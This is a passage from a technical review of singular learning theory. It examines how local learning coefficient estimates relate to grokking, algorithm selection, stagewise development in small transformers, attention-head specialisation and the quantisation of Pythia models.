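In the example above, with a loss difference of 0.00138, the critical sample size is a million. Halving the loss difference raises the critical size to about 2.1 million. The switch is abrupt, since with 1% more data than the critical size, the odds are already about 370,000 to 1 for the more complex solution. The exact critical size varies between data sets because the formula uses the training loss, which depends on the sample.

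A solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC gets more weight at every large sample size, so no switch occurs. At equal loss, the leading terms also give no switch, but the smaller terms can produce one. These include the constant in the volume law, which can differ greatly between two solutions. Suppose the solution whose LLC is lower by 100 has a constant that is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Its advantage of n¹⁰⁰ exceeds that factor only when n is above 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the solution with the higher LLC gets more weight below that size. At a million examples, the constant still reduces the odds in favor of the lower-LLC solution from 10⁶⁰⁰ to about 10²⁹⁹.

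### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's theory proves this rule only for Bayesian learning, and a network in training may never come near the region with the most posterior weight.

One argument for a link treats gradient descent as a sampler. Training on small batches adds noise to every step, as SGLD does deliberately. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses a result of Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) to argue that constant-step training can approximate sampling from a posterior, at a temperature set by the learning rate and batch size. The derivation assumes small steps, equally strong noise in every direction, and enough training for the network to reach equilibrium.

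These assumptions are doubtful for the solutions discussed here. If a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, every example's gradient is zero, so small batches add no noise and the weights stop changing. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes as a hypothesis, not a theorem, the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions with the most posterior probability.

### Grokking in quadratic networks

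Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. A common example is modular addition, in which the network receives two integers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. In the experiments of *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the network trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs for p = 53.

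The network has one hidden layer of K units, and each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The input has 2p entries, all zero except for one that marks a and one that marks b. Each of the p outputs is the score for one possible answer, and the loss is the squared error.

The study derives LLC formulas for two kinds of solution. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. In a solution that generalises, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a number and dividing its outgoing weights by the square of that number leaves the output unchanged, so 3p − 1 directions remain per unit. If no other changes to the weights cancel out, the LLC for K hidden units is K(3p − 1)/2. For a memorising solution, the study assumes that the incoming weights keep their random initial values and only the outgoing weights fit the data. The LLC then lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

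With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give an LLC of 80,896 for the generalising solution and between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for the memorising one. The study describes grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one, but here the generalising value is higher. The values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the incoming weights as fixed and the generalising formula lets them vary.

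A generalising solution could use fewer distinct hidden units than the network has. Its LLC would be below the upper memorising value only if it had at most 343 effective units, and below the lower value only if it had at most 35. However, trained networks of every width generalised, and their estimated LLC rose in proportion to width. According to the study, this is evidence that a wide network isn't just a small solution with redundant units added.

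The generalising formula is also too high for this task. Adding a constant to all of a hidden unit's weights from a and subtracting it from all its weights from b doesn't change the outputs, because every input contains exactly one a and one b. That removes one more direction per unit from the count. The formula gives 161,792, but a count of independent first-order changes to the outputs can't exceed the number of output values in the full addition table, which is 53³, or 148,877.

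The measurements can't establish the absolute values. The sampler used nβ = 30, so an estimate of 80,896 would require an average excess loss of about 2,700 per example, whereas a network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 1 per example. The study therefore tests only whether the estimate grows linearly with p and K. The estimate did grow linearly, but the upper memorising value, pK/2, is also linear in both.

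The estimates over the course of training are better evidence that complexity falls. In the main experiment, with 100 random seeds, training loss collapsed and training accuracy neared its maximum early on, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed poor. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy increased sharply. Its curve resembled the held-out loss curve, although the estimator used only training data. Experiments with other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decays (how strongly training pulls weights towards zero) gave similar curves.

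Part of the fall in the LLC estimate could reflect lower curvature rather than fewer constrained directions. With γ = 5 and nβ = 30, a direction counts less than half as much as a fully constrained one if its curvature is below about 0.17. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, also peaked before the network generalised and then fell. Later, the trace rose while the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau, which would not happen if every direction had only become flatter. The study suggests that weight decay continued to simplify the solution while making the remaining constrained directions steeper.

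Grokking was much less severe at higher learning rates, and peak LLC estimates were lower. The study measures severity as the average gap between training and held-out accuracy over all epochs, and sets it to zero for networks that end below 95% on the held-out pairs. The trend in severity held at several weight decays. The study's interpretation is that larger steps steer the network away from sharp, complex regions. Larger steps could also lower the severity just by taking the network along the same path in fewer epochs.

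Internal model selection doesn't predict the delay, because the training set is fixed and so the posterior doesn't change during training. The LLC can help identify which solution has more Bayesian weight, but how long a network takes to reach that solution depends on the optimiser.

### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

Wang and Murfet tried to control which solution a network learns by changing the LLCs. They used a task from Li and colleagues (2025), in which a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. For example, (()) is correct and )( is not.

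The training data leave out all sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. Two algorithms therefore give perfect answers on them. Nested checks the order of the brackets, and Equal-Count only compares the two totals. We can tell which algorithm a network has learned by testing it on the omitted sequences. A network that has learned Nested rejects nearly all of them, so its accuracy is close to 1, while one that has learned Equal-Count accepts nearly all of them, so its accuracy is close to 0.

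Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities to find examples that affect the two LLCs differently. A susceptibility is the rate at which the average of some quantity over sampled weights changes when one training example counts for more. Here the quantity is the excess loss, from which the LLC is estimated. The susceptibility can be calculated without retraining the network, from how the overall loss and the loss on that example vary together during sampling.

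Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 networks. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two types of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They had high susceptibilities in the Nested networks.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one type than of the other, and closing brackets are ahead for much of the sequence. They had high susceptibilities in the Equal-Count networks.

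Both algorithms reject all of these sequences, so adding more of them gives no evidence for one algorithm over the other. The original data had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. For the Almost Nested data set, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 incorrect sequences with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. They expected the first change to raise the LLC of Nested and the second to raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

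Wang and Murfet checked this on 15 of the original networks, without retraining them. On the Almost Nested data, the estimated LLC rose substantially for Nested networks and hardly changed for Equal-Count networks, as intended. On the Almost Equal data, it fell for all the networks, but most for Nested ones. This still shifted the difference in favour of Nested, but not in the way they had planned.

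They suggest that the change was too large for susceptibilities to predict its effect, since susceptibilities describe very small changes. The prediction could also be wrong partly because the susceptibility tracks the excess loss on the original data, whereas the new LLC depends on the loss on the new data.

Finally, they trained 100 new networks on each data set:

| Training data | Intended advantage | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
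|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | Nested | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. All 100 networks trained on Almost Nested learned Equal-Count. If every network had learned exactly one of the algorithms, the mean accuracy would be the share that learned Nested. By that estimate, training on Almost Equal raised the share from roughly 31% to 50%. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect of Almost Equal to the original frequencies of the sequences. A random sample of 100,000 contained about 500 almost nested sequences and 3,700 almost equal ones.

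Both changes shifted the results in the predicted direction, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation observed during training. It doesn't establish that the LLC caused the shift, because the new sequences could also change which algorithm is easier to learn from a random start. A useful control would be to change the data by the same amount while keeping the LLC difference the same. The sampler was also pulled strongly toward its starting point, with γ = 500 and nβ = 100, so the estimates mainly reflect directions with a curvature above about 5.

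The split on the original data is hard to reconcile with sampling from the posterior. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, an LLC difference of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1. A split of about 31 to 69 would require a difference of only 0.07, ignoring smaller terms. The random initial weights and the order of the data probably determine much of the outcome.

### Regression transformers that lose a general solution

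In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the two solutions have different losses. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight coefficients in the sum, called the task, are hidden from the transformer, which predicts each y from the current x and the earlier pairs in the sequence.

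Carroll and colleagues drew a fixed set of M tasks at random and used them for all the training sequences. The network can make good predictions in two ways. One is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the earlier pairs by least squares, with a penalty on large coefficients, and works for any task. The other solution is specialised and averages the M training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the earlier pairs. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does poorly on new ones. The difference in training loss between the two solutions shrinks as M grows.

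Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps at each of many values of M. They then measured its loss on new tasks throughout training. A selection of the results is:

| Training tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Solution at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Specialised |
| 32 | 3,180 | Specialised |
| 64 | 9,200 | Specialised |
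| 128 | 14,700 | Specialised |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose, so the network learned a general solution and then lost it as it specialised. With very few tasks it went straight to the specialised solution, and with 362 or more it approached ridge regression and stayed there. The networks' predictions on a training task they all shared followed the same pattern, with paths that bent towards ridge regression before turning away.

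Carroll and colleagues explain the three outcomes by a trade-off between loss and LLC. With few tasks, the specialised solution should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so ridge regression never has an advantage. With an intermediate number of tasks, the specialised solution has a lower loss but a higher LLC, because it has to store more tasks. The network should then learn ridge regression first and switch to the specialised solution later. With many tasks, the difference in loss is so small that this switch would require far more data.

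The estimates mostly agree with this account. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of ridge regression using the networks trained on many tasks. The estimate for the specialised networks rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed the ridge value at about the M where the temporary general solution first appeared. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, and they suspect that those networks only partly implement the specialised solution. They measured the LLC only in fully trained networks, whose solutions may differ from those that influenced the network earlier in training.

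Training resembles Bayesian learning more closely here than in grokking, because each step used 1,024 new sequences, so the amount of data grew with training time. But Carroll and colleagues use the free energy formula only to predict the order of events, not the step at which a network switches. The steps in the table are also hard to compare, because the learning rate rose until step 50,000. The trade-off between loss and complexity can't explain grokking, where complexity falls while loss stays nearly the same, unless the smaller terms in the free energy also contribute.

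The networks that stayed with ridge regression depart most clearly from the Bayesian prediction. For any finite number of tasks, the specialised solution has a lower loss, so it should always take over given enough data. By the end of training, the networks had seen 153.6 million sequences, so an LLC advantage of 100 for ridge regression would outweigh a loss difference of only about 0.000012 nats per sequence. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, and gradient descent following a different rule from the posterior. Their analysis doesn't settle which is right.

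## Small transformers: the coefficient over the course of training

Researchers have estimated the LLC at many points during training and compared it with what the network was learning at each one. Most of this work uses two small transformers, a language model with about 3.4 million weights and a regression model with about 50,000.

### A two-layer language model

Lau and colleagues trained a transformer with 3,355,016 weights to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. They trained it with ten random seeds, each time on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The network has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time. It has two layers of eight attention heads each. At every position in the text, an attention head gives weight to some of the earlier tokens and copies information from them. Lau and colleagues plot the ten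 final estimates of the learning coefficient without listing them, and describe them as a tiny fraction of the number of weights and remarkably stable between runs.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and estimated its LLC throughout training. The changes they list add up to a net rise of 57.7. If the estimate began near zero, the effective parameter count at the end was about 115, or 0.003% of the weights, compared with about 0.1% for the MNIST classifier.

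The sampler's settings explain part of the result. Training used 5 million sequences, but Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log 100, and Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 100/log 100, or about 21.7, where 100 is the number of sequences in a batch. With γ = 100, a direction counts half when its curvature is γ/(nβ), or about 4.6. With n = 5 million and β = 1/log n, that curvature would have been about 0.0003. Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in their text but as 200 in a table of settings, which would raise the curvature from 4.6 to 9.2.

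Chain length hardly affects the cut-off here, unlike in the ResNet18 experiments. Each chain had 200 steps, and with the step size of 0.001 that Lau and colleagues chose, the pull takes full effect within a few dozen.

With nβ at 21.7, a rise of 57.7 in the estimate means that the average increase in loss at the sampled weights grew by about 2.7 nats per token over training. Training lowered the loss by about 4.5 nats. By the end, moving from the trained weights to the sampled ones raised the loss by more than half as much as training had lowered it, so the quadratic approximation behind the cut-off is only rough here.

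### Five stages

Hoogland and colleagues looked for plateaus in the LLC curve and treated them as boundaries between stages. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary where the slope was zero, or where it was close to zero and the curve was at its flattest. The boundaries fell at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps out of 50,000.

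The last column of the table gives the change in the loss at the sampled weights, calculated from the two columns before it with nβ = 21.7.

| Steps | What develops | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Change in sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Bigrams | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.11 |
| 900–6,500 | Common n-grams | −1.22 | +22.5 | −0.18 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.25 |
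| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 | 0.00 |
| 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant found | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.26 |

A bigram is a pair of consecutive tokens. A network that has learned only bigrams predicts the next token from the current one alone. Hoogland and colleagues tested for this by comparing the network's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The two were closest at the first boundary, where the cross-entropy was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

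An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. The small vocabulary splits "Linux" into the 3-gram "L", "in", "ux", and predicting "ux" requires both tokens before it. It also requires their order, which the network gets from its positional embedding, a set of weights that represents each position in the text. Removing the positional embedding barely changed the loss before step 900 but increased it from then on. The network's predictions for common 3-grams and 4-grams also improved much more than its predictions at the same positions in ordinary text.

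The third and fourth stages build a mechanism that continues repeated sequences. When token B follows token A in a text, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from B to A and so marks B as having followed A. If A appears again later, an induction head in the second layer finds the marked token and raises the probability of B. For example, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the network predicts the later pieces much better after the name's first appearance.

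Hoogland and colleagues measured both types of head on random token sequences. In the third stage, attention to the previous token began to rise in the first-layer heads that later specialised in it. In the fourth stage, the two future induction heads began to attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The network also began to learn in context, meaning that its predictions improved as it read more of a text. Hoogland and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

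The heads that later became induction heads began reading the output of the previous-token heads near the start of the second stage, well before their own attention patterns changed. The stage boundaries therefore don't mark when a mechanism starts to form.

The sampled losses help explain the changes in the estimate. During the fourth stage, the loss at the trained weights fell by 0.40 nats, but the loss at the sampled weights hardly changed, so the estimate rose. The network's improvement in that stage, which came mostly from its induction heads, disappeared when the sampler moved the weights. In the third stage, the sampled loss fell slightly more than the loss at the trained weights, so the improvement remained when the sampler moved the weights and the estimate went down. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may have caused the estimate to fall, but they didn't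 investigate further.

A one-layer version of the network makes the link between plateaus and abilities look less exact. Like the original network, it matched the bigram frequencies best at about 900 steps and began to use its positional embedding then. But its estimated LLC falls between steps 400 and 900, and step 900 is the second boundary in its LLC curve. The two networks therefore reached this point in their behaviour at the same time, after different changes in the LLC.

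### A regression transformer that becomes simpler

The second network has 51,717 weights, in two layers with four attention heads each. It learns a smaller version of the regression task in the previous section, with eight pairs (x, y) per sequence and four numbers in each x. Hoogland and colleagues drew new regression coefficients for every sequence, so the network had no fixed set of training tasks to memorise, and training did not favour replacing a general solution with a specialised one.

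They trained it for 500,000 steps and again found five stages:

| Steps | What develops | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | The best constant prediction | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| 1,000–40,000 | In-context learning | −2.21 | +149 |
| 40,000–126,000 | Collapse in the last layer normalisation | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 126,000–320,000 | Collapse in earlier layer normalisations | −0.05 | −44.1 |
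| 320,000–500,000 | Little change | −0.029 | +3.56 |

In the first stage, the network learned to predict roughly zero for every input. The coefficients are zero on average, so this is the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs. In the second stage, it learned to infer the coefficients from those pairs. The estimated learning coefficient fell by 56.4 over the next two stages, about a third of its earlier rise, while the loss kept falling slightly.

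Layer normalisation rescales the list of numbers passing through the network at one position to have mean zero and variance one, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In the third stage, most of the weights in the last layer normalisation went rapidly to zero, as did the matching weights in the matrix after it. The network's prediction then depended on only a handful of the 64 entries. In the fourth stage, the same thing happened in earlier layers, most clearly before the first attention layer. Hoogland and colleagues call this layer norm collapse. It occurred without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on the weights.

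Other parts of the network became simpler. The matrix that turns each input into 64 numbers partly lost one of its five independent components. Some attention heads began to attend to the same positions regardless of the input.

Although the network became simpler during training, its predictions for inputs much larger than those in the training data became worse from about step 75,000 to step 130,000. Hoogland and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the input distribution.

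### How constraints can disappear while the loss falls

The LLC depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights rather than its value there, so a network can move to a point where the loss is lower and the weights are less constrained.

A single entry in a layer normalisation shows how this can happen. Let z be the rescaled entry, g its learned weight and b its bias. The next layer multiplies the result by k separate weights v₁ to v_k, so output j receives vⱼ·(gz + b). Suppose that the best network ignores this entry and that no other bias can compensate for b. The excess loss is then proportional to

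(v₁² + … + v_k²)·(g² + b²).

The entry has no effect on the network's output in two cases. If all k outgoing weights are zero, g and b are free, so k directions are constrained and the LLC is k/2. If instead g and b are zero, the outgoing weights are free, so only two directions are constrained and the LLC is 1. With k = 100, the LLC is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the network computes the same function. A path of constant loss connects the two cases, because g and b can shrink to zero while the outgoing weights are zero, and the outgoing weights can then take any values. If other parts of the network improve meanwhile, the loss falls along with the LLC.

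This calculation fits the fourth stage better than the third. Before an attention layer, each entry feeds many weights, so k is large. The last layer normalisation feeds only the prediction, a single number, so k is 1 and setting g to zero doesn't lower the LLC there. Any true fall in the LLC would have to come from earlier weights that write into entries the last layer no longer uses. The estimated LLC could still fall even if the true LLC didn't. When g and v₁ are both near zero, the excess loss behaves like g²v₁², which has an LLC of 1/2 but no curvature at the origin. If the sampler is pulled strongly towards the trained weights, the estimate includes almost none of that 1/2.

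Hoogland and colleagues note that their theoretical arguments require the weights to become exactly zero, but in practice the weights only become small. This matters less for the estimated LLC than for the exact LLC. In the example, the curvature along each outgoing weight is proportional to g² + b². If b is zero, reducing g from 1 to 0.1 divides the curvature by 100, which can bring it below the sampler's cut-off in many directions.

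Bayesian theory doesn't explain why the network was ever in the more complex state, since at every large sample size the posterior favours a solution with both lower loss and lower LLC. Hoogland and colleagues say that such a transition might arise from a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

### How firm the stages are

The stages recur with other random seeds. All five language models went through the first four stages, and in three of those models the last stage split in two. All five regression transformers went through all five stages, with small differences in timing.

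Some boundaries depend more on the method than others. The language model's curve turns from rising to falling at 6,500 steps and back to rising at 8,500, so its slope crosses zero at both points. At 900 and 17,000 steps the curve rises on both sides, and whether the method finds a plateau depends on how small the slope must be to count as one. The same applies to the regression model's boundaries at 1,000 and 126,000 steps. The amount of smoothing, the spacing of the measurements and the use of a logarithmic time scale also affect the result.

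When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the sampling on the regression transformer, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 4.2. The falls of 12.3 and 44.1 are well above that, but the final rise of 3.56 is smaller.

They also compared the LLC with the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. These measures and the LLC rose together early in the second stage of regression training. After about 20,000 steps, the curvature fell while the LLC continued to rise. The curvature and the LLC both fell early in the third stage, but after about 120,000 steps the curvature rose while the LLC fell. The Hessian measures showed only one of the four boundaries. The LLC curve therefore doesn't just follow the steepest directions, which dominate both Hessian measures, but moderate curvatures crossing the sampler's cut-off could still affect it.

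Hoogland and colleagues also checked whether the choice of loss function affected their estimates. The theory assumes independent examples, but a transformer makes many overlapping predictions from each sequence. They therefore constructed a proper likelihood by giving each sequence a random length and using only one prediction from it. For the regression transformer, the estimates at different points in training were in the same order as with the original loss, and their values were close except at the end of training.

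A more basic difficulty is that the LLC is defined at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the current weights is strong enough. But the strength of the pull also sets the cut-off, so choosing it to make the estimates stable also determines which directions they count.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their method goes beyond what the theory justifies. Their working hypothesis is that, at a plateau, some parts of the network are at critical points for some parts of the data, even though the whole network is still moving. The estimate might then be the LLC of a function that, unlike the population loss, has a critical point at the current weights, but they leave this question open.

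### Coincidence or cause

The experiments show that changes in the LLC and changes in the network happen at similar times, but not that one causes the other. To test for a cause, researchers would need to alter the degeneracy without directly altering the mechanism, and see whether the mechanism still develops. Hoogland and colleagues say that establishing a causal link is beyond the scope of their paper and would require progress in relating Bayesian learning to gradient descent.

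The titles of successive versions describe the link between the loss landscape and development differently. The original 2024 title mentions only a "developmental landscape". Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues titled a version for ICML, a machine learning conference, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. That title presents geometry as a way to detect stages. A revised preprint in February 2025 used the word "drives", which presents degeneracy as the cause. The journal version by Hoogland et al. (2025), *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, replaces "drives" with "and". Its abstract describes the results as "suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked", and the experiments don't support a stronger claim.

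### The coefficient of a single attention head

An estimate for the whole network can't show which component has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts the measurement in two ways, using the same two-layer language models.

The weight-refined LLC measures one component. The sampler moves only that component's weights and holds the rest at their trained values, so the volume law applies to the space of those weights alone. Each of the 16 heads has about 32,800 weights, so its LLC can be at most half that, about 16,400.

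The values for separate components don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. If a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the pair also has an LLC of 1/2, so the sum of the separate values is too high. The sum can also be too low. For the loss x²y² at the origin, fixing either weight at zero leaves the other completely free, so both separate values are zero, but the LLC of the pair is 1/2.

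Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by function. Some attend mainly to the previous or current token, and two are induction heads. The researchers call the rest multigram heads because removing one mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them. A typical multigram here has three or four tokens.

The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then separated. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, without giving it any information about what the heads do, and the groups matched the head types. Heads of the same type had curves of similar height and shape, with turning points at similar times.

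In the second layer, the heads with a high LLC at the end of training tended to have memorised more multigrams. Those with a low LLC tended to follow a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence or matching brackets. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a description length, since a long list of memorised sequences takes more information to specify than a short rule. It is also some of the best evidence that the estimates track internal structure, because Wang and colleagues classified the heads without using the LLC.

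### The same head on different data

The data-refined LLC keeps the trained network but calculates the loss on other data. Wang and colleagues used code from GitHub. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected higher estimates for induction heads on code than on the ordinary training data. They expected lower estimates for heads that had memorised multigrams rare in code, and both predictions held.

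The two induction heads had nearly identical LLC estimates on the ordinary data at the end of training, but on code one of them had a clearly higher estimate. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate, these more often involved punctuation and special characters, which supported the inference.

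The estimates on code have an additional weakness because training fitted the weights to the whole text collection. A head's weights are therefore probably not at a minimum of the loss on code alone, and a downward slope in that loss can lower the estimate. The loss on code may also curve differently, which would change how many directions have curvature above the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues then combined both restrictions to look for cooperation between the layers. A one-layer transformer can predict only simple multigrams, so they used the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer as the data. Each head's LLC on these data measures how much its weights contribute to predicting simple multigrams. They compared this LLC with the same head's LLC on ordinary text.

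The two sets of estimates were similar early in training and separated around the third stage. From then on, the estimates on the simple data fell for the first-layer multigram heads, while those for the second-layer heads rose until the last stage. A fall was easy to explain for heads that had become previous-token or induction heads, but the first-layer multigram heads had kept their role. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads had stopped handling some simple multigrams and begun to handle more complex ones together with second-layer heads. They report that other interpretability methods support the existence of this circuit, which nobody had described before.

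The true LLCs of these heads are unknown, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that their estimates are accurate. They say only that they have reason to believe the estimates rank the heads correctly by true LLC. Their analysis relies more on the shapes of whole curves than on the final values.

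## Pythia language models: does the coefficient predict compressibility?

Compressing a model is one way to check its LLC estimate without relying on the sampler. If the loss constrains few weight directions, rounding the weights coarsely should not raise the loss much.

In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues gave this idea a theoretical basis and tested it on the Pythia language models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion weights. The largest networks that Lau and colleagues tested against exact values had about 100 million weights. Rounding, or quantisation, is also useful in practice. Meta used it to roughly halve the memory its Llama models need.

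### Minimum description length

The theory starts from the principle of minimum description length, which holds that a good model compresses its data well, even after adding the bits needed to describe the model. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) showed experimentally that deep networks can compress their training data by this measure, even though they have so many weights to describe. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for description-length objectives that could guide the training of transformers.

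A two-part code transmits a model and then the data, encoded using that model. Suppose a sender transmits the results of 1,000 tosses of a biased coin by first sending an estimate of the bias and then encoding the tosses with it. A more precise estimate takes more bits but shortens the encoded tosses. The total message is shortest when the estimate has a precision of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. This gives about 32 possible values, which take about 5 bits to distinguish, or half of log₂ 1,000.

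The excess length of a code is its extra length compared with a code built on the true distribution. In a regular model, each parameter costs half of log n, as the coin's bias does, so the excess length is (d/2)·log n to leading order. Urdshals and colleagues prove that for a singular model some two-part code has an excess length of

λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. Here λ is the global learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity, and these are the same complexity terms as in the free energy. The code works as follows:

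1. The sender and receiver agree on a list of distributions from the model, such that every distribution in the model has a KL divergence of at most a/n from one on the list, where a is a constant.
2. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best and transmits the position of its nearest neighbour on the list. A distribution that fills a fraction V of the weight space, counting everything within the tolerance, costs −log V.
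3. The sender encodes the data using the listed distribution.

The second part of the message is longer than the ideal code by only a bounded amount. The length of the first part follows from the volume law with ε = a/n and contributes the λ·log n term. A tolerance much finer than 1/n would lengthen the first part for no benefit, because the best-fitting distribution is already off by about 1/n. A coarser tolerance of g/n, where g grows with n, would lengthen the second part by about g and shorten the first by only λ·log g.

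The theorem assumes the usual conditions of singular learning theory, including an analytic loss, relatively finite variance and a bounded weight space. It also assumes that the examples are independent, that the possible outcomes are finite in number, and that the model gives each outcome at least a fixed minimum probability. One step of the proof assumes that the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each full context as a single example.

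This choice makes the proof's constants enormous. One is at least half the number of possible outcomes. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and contexts of 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of that constant is at least about 22,000, whereas log n is about 18 for 100 million contexts. The proof therefore allows the bounded term to be more than a thousand times as large as λ·log n. The term may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish a code length for any real data set.

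### From volume to bits per weight

The code in the theorem is not one that engineers could use. They round each weight to the nearest point on a grid with some spacing h. The loss is certain to rise by less than ε if the whole grid cell around the trained weights lies inside the low-loss region. In what they call a less formal argument, Urdshals and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one, that the cell's volume is no larger than the region's. The cell's volume is proportional to h^d, so at the limit, without constants and logarithms,

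h^d = ε^λ.

The number of grid levels is proportional to 1/h, and its logarithm is the number of bits per weight:

b ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. For two weights with excess loss x², λ is 1/2, and the volume condition gives h = ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, the cell is 0.1 wide, but the low-loss strip is 0.02 wide. At the edge of the cell, the excess loss is 25 times the tolerance. The strip has enough area because it is long in the y direction, but the square cell is too wide to fit inside it.

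The average rise in loss is a fairer test, because rounding doesn't move every weight to the edge of its cell. If the loss is quadratic and the rounding errors are independent and uniform over each cell, the expected rise is h²/24 times the trace of the Hessian, where h is the grid spacing. A network with 1,000 weights of curvature 1 and another with 10 weights of curvature 100 and 990 free weights both have a trace of 1,000. The same spacing therefore raises their expected loss equally, although their LLCs are 500 and 5. A compression scheme could give the free weights in the second network no bits, but not if it uses the same grid for every weight.

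The formula also doesn't account for the total number of bits a network needs. Urdshals and colleagues set ε to 0.5, so log₂(1/ε) is 1 and the formula reduces to λ/d. Since λ is at most d/2, the prediction is at most half a bit per weight. Their rounding scheme needs at least three values per weight, or about 1.6 bits, so most of the required bits must come from the constants the formula omits. In a regular model, for example, quadrupling every curvature halves the allowed spacing, which adds one bit per weight but leaves λ unchanged.

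### The Pythia experiment

Pythia is a family of language models that Biderman and colleagues released in 2023 with checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. All the models saw the same text from the Pile in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues used nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Training continued to step 143,000, but they left out the later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable.

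To quantise a model, they clipped every weight to the range from −c to c and rounded it to one of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values, including zero. With n_q = 16, for example, the 15 values are c/7 apart. They chose the c that gave the quantised model the lowest loss.

The critical n_q is the smallest n_q at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats per token. A rise of that size lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 39%, so a model at this limit is clearly damaged. Urdshals and colleagues chose 0.5 because many of the loss curves bend sharply around that value, and they report that other tolerances gave similar patterns.

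They estimated the LLC with a sampler much like the RMSProp-SGLD that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend, using γ = 300, nβ = 30, and four chains of 200 steps each, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion weights. They reduced the learning rate with model size, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, and compared estimates only within the same model.

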